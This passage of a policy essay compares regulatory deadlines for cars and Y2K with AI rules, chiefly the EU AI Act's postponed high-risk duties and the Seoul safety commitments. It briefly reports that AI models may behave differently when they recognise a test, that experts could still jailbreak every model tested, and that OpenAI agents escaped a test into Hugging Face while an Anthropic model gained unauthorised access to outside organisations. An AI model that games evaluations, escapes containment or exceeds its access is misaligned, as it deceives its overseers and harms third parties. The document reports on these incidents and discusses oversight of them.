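| Limits for 1977 to 1979 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Limits for 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits for 1981 onwards | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

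New cars met the 1981 limits on time. The hydrocarbon cut came five years late and the carbon monoxide cut six. Congress kept the original nitrogen oxide limit only as a research goal. But the interim limits for 1975 were 83 per cent below an uncontrolled car's emissions of both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, so the deadline produced a large improvement even though it was missed.

Lack of knowledge explains less of the later delay than of the first. In May 1977 Muskie listed nine California models, from all four big American carmakers, that already met the full limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in EPA tests. Engineers had clearly solved much of the problem by then, though Muskie was promoting his own bill and a few good results don't prove that a company can build millions of cars to the same standard.

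### Why carmakers only partly believed the threat

The EPA could refuse to certify a car for sale if it failed the limits. Refusing certification to Ford, General Motors and Chrysler together would have closed most of the industry. The court wrote in 1973 that the power would "undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on cars. Muskie himself had told the Senate that Congress would act if a shutdown were approaching.

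A company that expected its rivals to miss the limits too could therefore be fairly confident of a postponement. The court saw that this could penalise the company that did best. Ford had concentrated on the most effective type of converter, while General Motors had mainly tested another. If General Motors failed at the last moment and the government relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cars that cost more and drove worse.

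General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave suggest that Chrysler may not have, because it believed the EPA would not enforce an act that left the agency so few options (reported in Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, *Regulator credibility*, 2008).

The threat behind the emission limits was still more credible than a similar one about airbags. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the limits with a 1969 Department of Transportation mandate for airbags, which did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They argue that politics and the way each agency implemented its rule explain the difference, rather than cost and complexity. The road safety agency could postpone its own rule, whereas the EPA needed Congress to grant any delay beyond the short suspensions the law allowed, so carmakers had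 more to gain by fighting the safety agency.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this treats the technology as a "black box". Gerard and Lave judged that carmakers had suitable versions of both devices in time, but a device's first appearance shows little about how hard it is to develop with suppliers and fit to every model. Likewise, a firm deadline for AI may not be enough if the remaining technical work is much harder than legislators suppose.

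In 1977 Congress also gave the EPA a penalty it could more plausibly use, though for factories and power stations instead of cars. The owner of a plant that missed its date would pay each quarter what the delay had saved. If pollution equipment would cost a factory $200,000 a quarter in repayments and $50,000 to run, and the owner had spent $100,000 that quarter on preparing to comply, the penalty would be $150,000. This removes the gain from waiting without closing the factory, but regulators can calculate it only if they know what compliance costs, which they cannot know for a method that does not yet exist.

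### What a date can require of AI developers

The 1970 emission limits were less ambitious than they appeared. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that firms can meet with technology that has worked in an experiment or pilot but has not yet been developed for wide commercial use. Carmakers and chemical firms had been researching catalytic converters since the 1950s, according to a Department of Transportation report. Anyone with the right equipment could also measure whether a car met the limits.

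In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review of the research, Hart (2018) concludes that firms are more likely to innovate in response to a rule if they can see a promising technical route. Otherwise they tend to fight it. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which they could not yet do at a reasonable price. A decade of lobbying and lawsuits followed, with little new vehicle development, and the state had to scale the rule back.

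AI safety duties differ widely on this test. Developers can already publish risk assessments, keep records and report serious incidents within a set number of days, so legislators can give these duties an ordinary compliance date. A risk assessment, however, can be no better than the tests behind it.

Protection against misuse is improving, but no developer can guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. A rule that safeguards must withstand a certain number of hours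 of expert attack would resemble a limit in grams per mile, but no developer can meet a rule that safeguards must never be bypassed.

Showing that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations is harder still. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 test conversations chosen at random from its normal use. Standard statistics give 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations. If it has 10 million a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The test supports no conclusion about conversations unlike those sampled, such as those where someone gives the model a new kind of task or more power.

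The EPA also had to predict from limited tests in 1972, but its engineers could check a prediction by driving a car for 50,000 miles. AI evaluators have no equivalent check, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built similar behaviour into cars, with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. Investigators could expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, but AI evaluators may not have thought to create the situation in which a model is dangerous.

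Developers and regulators therefore rely on oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on these abilities and examines how they might deteriorate. The research behind it, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis, so its forecasts are informed judgements.

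*Y2K*, an essay, recommends the year 2000 effort as a model for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But the essay and the discussion below it also mention several ways in which the year 2000 problem was easier. Programmers knew how to fix it, and a repaired system stayed repaired. Anyone could also see the danger in advance by changing a clock. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.

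The pressure on companies is easier to copy. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they would not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems could handle the new dates. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems were ready. Auditors and insurers could press AI developers in similar ways, but only to adopt precautions that already exist.

### When AI changes during the lead time

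Sweden's four years of preparation worked partly because buses changed little between 1963 and 1967. Cars changed more between 1970 and 1981, but they still burned petrol, and a gram of carbon monoxide remained just as harmful.

AI developers release new systems much faster than legislators can write rules for them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems in two years, or more than one a month. If a regulator needs 18 months to turn a good test into a binding rule, and developers release a new generation every six months, the test will be three generations old when it becomes compulsory. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will be more than three years old when the first of them apply.

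Some of this change helps, because safeguards may improve during the lead time, as they did between the two generations the institute tested. A requirement that looks impossible when legislators adopt it may be routine by the deadline. But methods can also stop working. An audit designed for a model that answers questions may miss what a model does when it works alone for hours. Advances in car design, by contrast, did not make catalytic converters less effective. A long lead time gives AI companies longer to prepare, but it also makes them more likely to prepare for outdated requirements.

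### Setting dates without a known method

One remedy is to fix the duty and its date in law and let a regulator settle the technical details later. In 1970 Congress itself set the size of the cuts in car emissions, so changing them permanently took another act, and by 1977 carmakers could use the prospect of a shutdown to get one. In 1990 Congress authorised the EPA to set the limits for 2004 onwards, according to Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA*. Carlson and Burtraw's *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* argues more generally that climate policy must last for decades and still adapt to new information. But companies can't prepare for details nobody has written, as makers of high-risk AI found when the standards for their systems were late. A regulator with the power to update a rule may also use it to weaken the rule. Legislators can limit both problems by requiring the regulator to publish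 the details at least a year before the date.

Shorter stages reduce the risk of asking for too much at once. Ruckelshaus's plan for California let companies find production faults on a tenth of their sales. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to try a new safeguard with a limited group of users before a general release. But companies may do only the minimum at each stage, as Muskie accused the carmakers of doing. Hart finds that companies are more likely to innovate if they expect the rules to keep getting stricter, so it helps to announce the later stages at the start.

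Scheduled reviews can also produce knowledge that no single company would share. A 1969 settlement with the government had forbidden carmakers to exchange research on emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an "information vacuum". At hearings between 1972 and 1975, the EPA gathered evidence from carmakers and converter manufacturers, using subpoenas where necessary. But the hearings also let the companies regularly ask for more time, which the EPA granted in 1973 and 1975. A review is less likely to become a negotiation over delay if it can change the test but not the date, and if people with no stake in the outcome conduct it, as the National Academy did.

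Duties can be triggered by a model's capabilities instead of a date. A developer would have to meet a stricter requirement once its model could, for instance, give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, whenever that happened. This suits a fast-changing technology better than any fixed date. But somebody has to measure the capability, and the developer gains from a low score. A model may also reach the threshold before anyone knows how to make it safe, and the developer would then have to withhold it. The threat of blocking a model's release is more believable than the Clean Air Act's threat of blocking car sales, because an AI company could go on selling its older models, whereas in 1977 the carmakers had no legal 1978 models to sell.

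Whichever remedy legislators choose, they need to decide in advance what rule applies if the method still does not exist by the deadline. The interim limits of 1973 served this purpose for cars and brought most of the benefit of the original limits. For an AI system whose behaviour nobody can vouch for, the interim rule could require a person's approval for certain actions, such as moving large sums of money, which developers can already build in.

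## The EU AI Act's staged deadlines, and three dated AI rules elsewhere

In the AI Act, EU legislators planned for delays by allowing the Commission to write substitutes, called common specifications, if the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems did not arrive. By the summer of 2026 both the standards and the specifications were late. The Act had no interim limits like those that made American carmakers cut emissions in 1975 while they worked on the full cuts, and legislators moved the deadline instead.

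### The timetable since July 2026

The table combines the European Parliament's timeline with the dates in the EU's amending regulation. Lead times are rounded to whole months and run from the date of the original Act (13 June 2024) or of the amending regulation (8 July 2026).

| Date | What begins | Lead time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; a duty to build up staff's knowledge of AI | 8 |
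| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, at first without fines; rules on national authorities, notified bodies and penalties | 14 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot; the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules | 26 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on sale before August | 5 |
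| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing AI systems | 13 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III (first set for August 2026) | 17 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I (first set for August 2027) | 25 |

Parliament voted for the amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Until then, a company that wanted to be sure of complying had to keep preparing for the August deadline.

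### Why the high-risk duties moved

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first standard to gain legal force, EN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2026, 41 months after the request and 18 months after the first deadline. It covers how a company should organise its procedures and records, but there is still no harmonised standard for, say, how accurate or robust the system must be.

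A finished standard takes time to gain legal force, three months in the case of EN 18286. The Commission later proposed giving companies at least six months between support becoming available and their duties starting. Allowing for both periods, standards for duties starting in August 2026 had to be finished by early November 2025. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025.

Member states were also late in setting up their national authorities, which were due by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Germany suggested extending the governments' deadline, or having the Commission wait before taking late governments to court.

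In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, called for a two-year delay to the AI Act, arguing that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four and a half months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

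The companies' strongest point was that complying on time could cost them money. Suppose a firm spends €300,000 on its own interpretation of the law, and a standard published a year later makes half of that work useless. The firm has lost €150,000 that a rival could have saved by waiting. Legislators accepted a version of this argument when they wrote in the preamble to the amending law that keeping the August 2026 date risked raising costs too much.

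The argument is stronger for some companies than for others. A maker of AI for medical devices may be unable to sell without a notified body's approval, so missing assessors are a barrier for it. Most companies in the Annex III group assess their own products, and standards are voluntary. These companies could have complied in August 2026, though at higher cost and with less certainty that an authority would agree with their assessments.

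Consumer and digital rights groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the network EDRi, opposed the Commission's package as deregulation that mainly benefited large technology companies. Postponing the high-risk duties also keeps software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers outside the new rules for longer. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay.

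The 16-month delay also added 16 months' worth of new products to the group exempt from the requirements. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a system before the date can go on selling further copies of the same type and model afterwards, with no new certificate. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for compliance, 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a rival's tool launched in January 2028 would have to meet them all.

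Spain objected to this exemption during the negotiations. It wanted every existing high-risk system to comply by August 2030, whoever used it, because otherwise those systems would have no effective oversight. The final law kept the exemption. It may shrink quickly, since AI companies change their products often and a change of underlying model could well count as a significant change. But the exemption also gives a company a reason not to change a system's design, even to make it safer.

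### The argument over a conditional date

The Commission's plan to postpone the duties tied their start to a decision by the Commission that adequate support, such as standards and guidance, was available. The duties would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems. If the Commission never issued the decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Like the Maastricht plan for the euro, this plan combined a condition with a backstop date, so unlike the American 85 per cent rule it could not delay the change indefinitely.

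Denmark, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time, asked the other governments what they thought. Its discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), put four questions to them for a meeting on 15 December. Did they agree that more time was needed? Were the proposed extensions too long or too short? Should the two groups of systems have different dates? On the mechanism itself, they could choose between four answers:

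- support it as the Commission had written it
- support it, but give member states or the AI Board, their joint committee on the Act, more say in judging whether the support was adequate
- prefer dates that did not depend on support at all
- propose something else

By February 2026 the Council's draft had fixed dates. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2026) collects written comments on the draft from 21 governments. Germany agreed with the Commission that standards were indispensable, but thought the Commission's plan would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It wanted a fixed 12-month extension for both groups. Estonia and Ireland also asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan, and Sweden strongly supported the dates in the draft. Denmark agreed, but noted that the draft also seemed to postpone the Commission's own guidelines on which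 systems count as high-risk. The guidelines had been due on 2 February 2026 but had not appeared, and Denmark wanted them at least six months before the duties began. The final law did not postpone the Commission's duty to issue these guidelines.

Germany also asked who would judge whether the support was adequate, and by what criteria. The Commission had requested the standards and was writing the guidance, so it would have been judging its own work. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, would have had to accept its decision. If the plan was kept, Germany wanted member states to share in that decision.

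The Council settled on fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two committees of the Parliament did the same on 18 March (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Both chose the two dates the Commission had proposed as backstops.

The EU probably lost very little by fixing the dates. For the Annex III duties to start earlier than 2 December 2027, the Commission would have had to declare the support adequate before 2 June 2027. Only one standard had gained legal force by October 2026, so progress would have had to speed up suddenly. If the Commission had issued its decision on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September, three months sooner, but companies would have had only six months' certain notice instead of nearly 17.

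A conditional date would also have given some influence over the timing to people with an interest in it, because companies send many of the experts who write European standards. Nobody has shown that any of them slowed the work down, but the Commission's plan would have rewarded delay until the backstop, and outsiders would have struggled to detect it. In late November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

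Austria proposed instead that the duties begin in August 2026 as planned, with a delay only in the power to fine. Authorities could have advised companies and required corrections in the meantime. This grace period would have rewarded companies that had prepared. It would have suited most Annex III systems, whose makers do their own assessments, much better than Annex I products. A manufacturer that needs a notified body cannot lawfully sell without one, even if nobody fines it. The plan also needed working national authorities to give the advice, and in March most governments had not even named a contact point.

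The standards can be late again even though the dates are now fixed. Estonia wanted the law to require the Commission to deliver standards and guidance before the new deadlines. The final text has only a weaker sentence in the preamble, that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time.

### Stages that held

Most of the Act's other dates have held or moved only slightly. The bans of February 2025 had a lead time of under eight months, but a company doesn't need a standard to stop doing something. Public authorities were poorly prepared, and the Commission published its guidelines on the banned practices two days after the bans began. Enforcement was weak at first because the rules on penalties started only in August 2025, and many countries then had no authority to apply them.

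The duty on AI literacy, which began on the same day, originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. Legislators had concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. A company that invested heavily in training in 2025 may conclude that even rules already in force can be relaxed.

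The duties for general-purpose AI models worked best as a transition. They began in August 2025, and the Act barred the Commission from enforcing them for the first year. The voluntary Code of Practice came out only three weeks before the duties began, but the grace year gave companies time to adapt. The companies' letter of July 2025 had asked to pause these duties too, but both the duties and their enforcement began on time. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative during the grace year and that the regulator now expects companies to have used it.

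This stage had several advantages. The duties fall on a small number of companies, many of them very large, and one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, enforces them. The high-risk duties, by contrast, depend on two standards organisations, 27 governments and, for some products, private assessors, any of which can be late.

The deadline for marking AI-made content was more contested. From August 2026, companies must build machine-readable marks into the images, sound, video and text that their systems generate. The marks are invisible to the public, but platforms and fact-checkers can detect them. The Commission proposed giving systems already on sale six more months, until February 2027. Poland called this a red line. It argued that the marks were among the few safeguards that work before manipulated content spreads, and offered a compromise that would delay the marking by three months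 and the penalties by six. Belgium, Greece and Spain opposed any extension, and Austria said companies had already had enough time. Germany wanted an extra year for systems used only in industry, because a code of practice on marking was late. The Parliament's committees proposed a three-month extension.

Legislators agreed on four extra months, to 2 December 2026, for systems already on sale. Systems that first went on sale after 2 August had to comply from the first day, and organisations that publish deepfakes had to label them from August. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the code on marking by mid-August. Signing is a promise to comply, which is weaker evidence of readiness than a test of whether the marks are there.

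The ban on sexual images made without consent also began on 2 December, after a lead time of less than five months. That was reasonable because methods for preventing such images already exist. The preamble to the amending law lists several, including cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse and filtering its output. A company whose system was never meant for such images complies if its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", even if someone occasionally gets round them. It is too early to know how well either December rule is working.

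### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, received additional questions. The office also opened complaint channels for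 the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers.

Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

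Regnier, who had ruled out a pause in July 2025, told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

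Up to late November, the office was reported only to have asked questions. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The disagreement is possible because the Act excludes research models and the OpenAI agents were taking part in a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and two other groups have urged EU leaders to follow the questions with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their own models, since the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

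Four months is a short time to investigate a company, and it is normal to ask questions first. But companies preparing for December 2027 will look at what happens to OpenAI and Anthropic. They would learn little about the rules for high-risk systems from a finding that the Act did not apply, but more from a clear breach that had no consequence.

The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems, as well as models. It has sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same corporate group, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties for refusing to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. This should avoid some of the unevenness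 that weakened the EU's rule on online payments. But most makers of high-risk systems are ordinary software firms or manufacturers, and they will answer to whatever authority their own country has set up.

### What would put the new dates at risk

By mid-2027 it should be clear whether the December 2027 deadline is realistic. The best test is the lead time in the plan that legislators rejected, which gave companies six months between the arrival of support and the start of the Annex III duties. On that schedule, the important standards must be in the Official Journal by 2 June 2027. CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by early March if publication takes three months, as it did for EN 18286. For Annex I products, the plan allowed 12 months, so the corresponding dates are 2 August and early May 2027. If EN 18286 is still the only one published in June, companies will be in the same position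 as in late 2025.

Some of the Commission's guidance is already scheduled to come later than this test allows:

| Support | Due | Time left before the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Form for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which some users of Annex III systems must complete | Draft open for comment until 15 January 2027 | Depends on the final version |
| Guidelines on combining the Act with product law | 1 August 2027 | 12 months (Annex I) |
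| Decisions on which duties to limit where product law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2027 | 12 months, less the time for objections (Annex I) |
| Guidance on monitoring systems after sale | 2 September 2027 | 3 months (Annex III) |

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the decisions on overlapping duties, and can extend that period by three months. Manufacturers may therefore not know until early 2028 which of the Act's duties product law will cover instead.

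A shortage of assessors is the main risk for 2028. From 27 July 2026 to 27 January 2028, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices under other EU laws can, on certain conditions, assess the AI in them without a separate designation. That permission ends six months before the Annex I duties begin. After that, only bodies designated under the AI Act can do the work, when demand is likely to be highest. Too few designated bodies also held up the Medical Device Regulation. The EU has made designation easier this time by letting a body apply once for several laws. Comparing the number of bodies designated by mid-2027 with the number of products that need them would show whether that has been enough.

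The number of countries with a working authority is also useful and easy to collect. If a third of governments still have no working authority by summer 2027, keeping the date would let companies in some countries ignore the law.

The first postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. At the same speed, a second one would have to start by 27 March 2027 to take effect before 2 December. EU institutions can move faster, as they did for medical devices in the pandemic. But a second postponement would become less likely if spring passed without a proposal, and more likely if there were talk of a new simplification package that includes the Act. Companies that have seen one delay will watch for another, and judging by the preparation model, some will stop work when they hear of it.

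Surveys showing that few companies are ready will be less informative, because firms can catch up late, as American securities firms did in 2024. Makers of recruitment software could do the same late in 2027, but only if the standards exist by then.

The December 2027 deadline seems more at risk from missing standards, and the August 2028 deadline from missing assessors. Legislators could more safely keep the first deadline, even if some standards are late, because most of the companies it affects assess themselves. They could then apply Austria's idea of withholding fines for a fixed time to the systems it covers.

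### China, South Korea and Colorado

Other governments have dated AI rules too, and three of them handled a missing or unpopular requirement differently.

| Rule | Decision | First date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: labels on AI-made content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Date kept |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Date kept, fines withheld for at least a year |
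| Colorado: AI Act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026, then replaced by a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027 |

China's internet regulator and three other agencies published their labelling rule in March 2025 together with a compulsory technical standard, and both took effect on 1 September. Companies must put a visible label on AI-made content and hidden data in the file, and platforms must check for the hidden data. Companies had less than six months to prepare, but they knew from the first day what a correct label looked like. In the EU, companies facing a similar duty had more than two years' notice but spent most of it waiting for the details. The Chinese government can issue a rule and its standard together because it controls both, whereas the EU asks independent bodies to write standards. China's rule is also much narrower than the EU's high-risk duties.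 Labelling a picture is a known technique, but no agency could have published a standard for whether a recruitment tool is fair and given companies six months to meet it. China's rule took effect on schedule, but that doesn't prove the labels work, since people can strip hidden data from a file.

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers more ground, including "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as health care and hiring. Companies had a little over a year to prepare, but the detailed decree was still in draft in November 2025, two months before the Act applied. The government kept the date but promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Austria wanted a similar arrangement for the EU. Companies must still follow the law during the grace period and can ask the ministry for help. The grace period has no fixed end, whereas the American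 identity-card rule has a published final date.

Colorado's law would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect, so companies had reason to doubt the date from the beginning. Legislators failed to agree on changes in spring 2025, postponed the law in a special session that August, and replaced it in May 2026. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results. Companies that prepared for the 2024 law ended up worse off than those that ignored it, because they paid for work the state no longer requires.

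## Setting one date for safety standards across AI companies

AI companies would be less exposed to changes of mind like Colorado's if they agreed among themselves on safety standards and a date for adopting them. Governments have brought the companies together to try something like this, notably at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. The Seoul promises were due in February 2025, so their outcome is known. The first White House deadlines are on 31 December 2026.

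### Report formats and delayed models

The value of a common date depends on the standard. Adopting a shared format for safety reports is like drivers choosing which side of the road to use. If all companies describe their tests in the same way, customers and regulators can compare them, and no company gains much from using its own format. Holding back a profitable model until it is safer is like the choice facing the two firms that would each rather skip a costly measure. A company that waits while its rivals release their models loses customers to them, whatever date they agreed on.

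Few real standards are purely coordination problems or purely prisoner's dilemmas. In February 2025 the G7 introduced a common questionnaire on AI safety practices, with public answers. Six of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) come from G7 countries. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and graded by seven outside experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered the questionnaire, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. The three that answered also have the three highest overall grades. A common format makes companies easy to compare, which benefits those with good practices to report and gives the others a reason to stay out. Even a reporting format is therefore partly a prisoner's dilemma.

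### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable general-purpose AI models. By the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, each signer was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. Each also had to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

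The signers included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more joined before the deadline, bringing the total to 20. The promise was voluntary and carried no penalty, and companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

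Nearly nine months was enough time for the companies to write a safety framework, and Anthropic had already published one in September 2023. Even so, at most 12 of the 20 companies published on time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter standard when it graded the original 16 signers nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten of them, including Meta and xAI, had missed some part of the promise. It gave six an F, and its best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

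The date prompted some companies to publish frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. All 12 existed by March, so at least seven must have appeared in the first three months.

Then progress stopped. METR still counted 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025, and Mistral and Z.ai had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. People who missed the television switchover or the ARPANET date caught up quickly because they had lost their picture or their connection, while a company that missed the Seoul date lost little except some reputation.

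Some of the missing signers may have thought the promise did not apply to them, since it covered only frontier models. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six published nothing. They include all three Chinese signers (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Chinese companies have made a similar promise at home, though. Seventeen signed a set of commitments whose wording is close to the Seoul text, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

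### Twelve documents, six with both stopping rules

METR's December 2025 comparison of the frameworks shows how much of the promise each company carried over into its own document:

| What the company did | Number of the 20 signers |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Set thresholds, and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

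The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Others had only one of the two stopping rules. Amazon and xAI, for example, gave conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

Even the fuller documents left the companies a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they scored written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. But vague wording weakens a promise in any field, and most companies used phrases like "may consider"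 for steps as serious as pausing development. Meta limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Since then the leading companies have weakened the most demanding part of the promise. Anthropic's policy had committed it to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its pause commitments, that Meta has weakened its own, and that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

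The reviewers are not neutral. The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several panellists share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But anyone can compare the old and new versions of the commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some had weakened without a clear explanation. Four of the six companies that had both stopping rules have now loosened them. The index did not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

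The two firms' payoff table predicts this, and there is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops alone, its customers and researchers may move to less careful rivals, and the world may end up no safer. On this view, nobody should have expected a company to keep the original promise, and a conditional promise is at least honest. But a company under commercial pressure will find this argument convincing whether or not it is true. An unconditional promise to pause was also most valuable when rivals carried on, which is the situation that now excuses a company from pausing.

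### The White House accord

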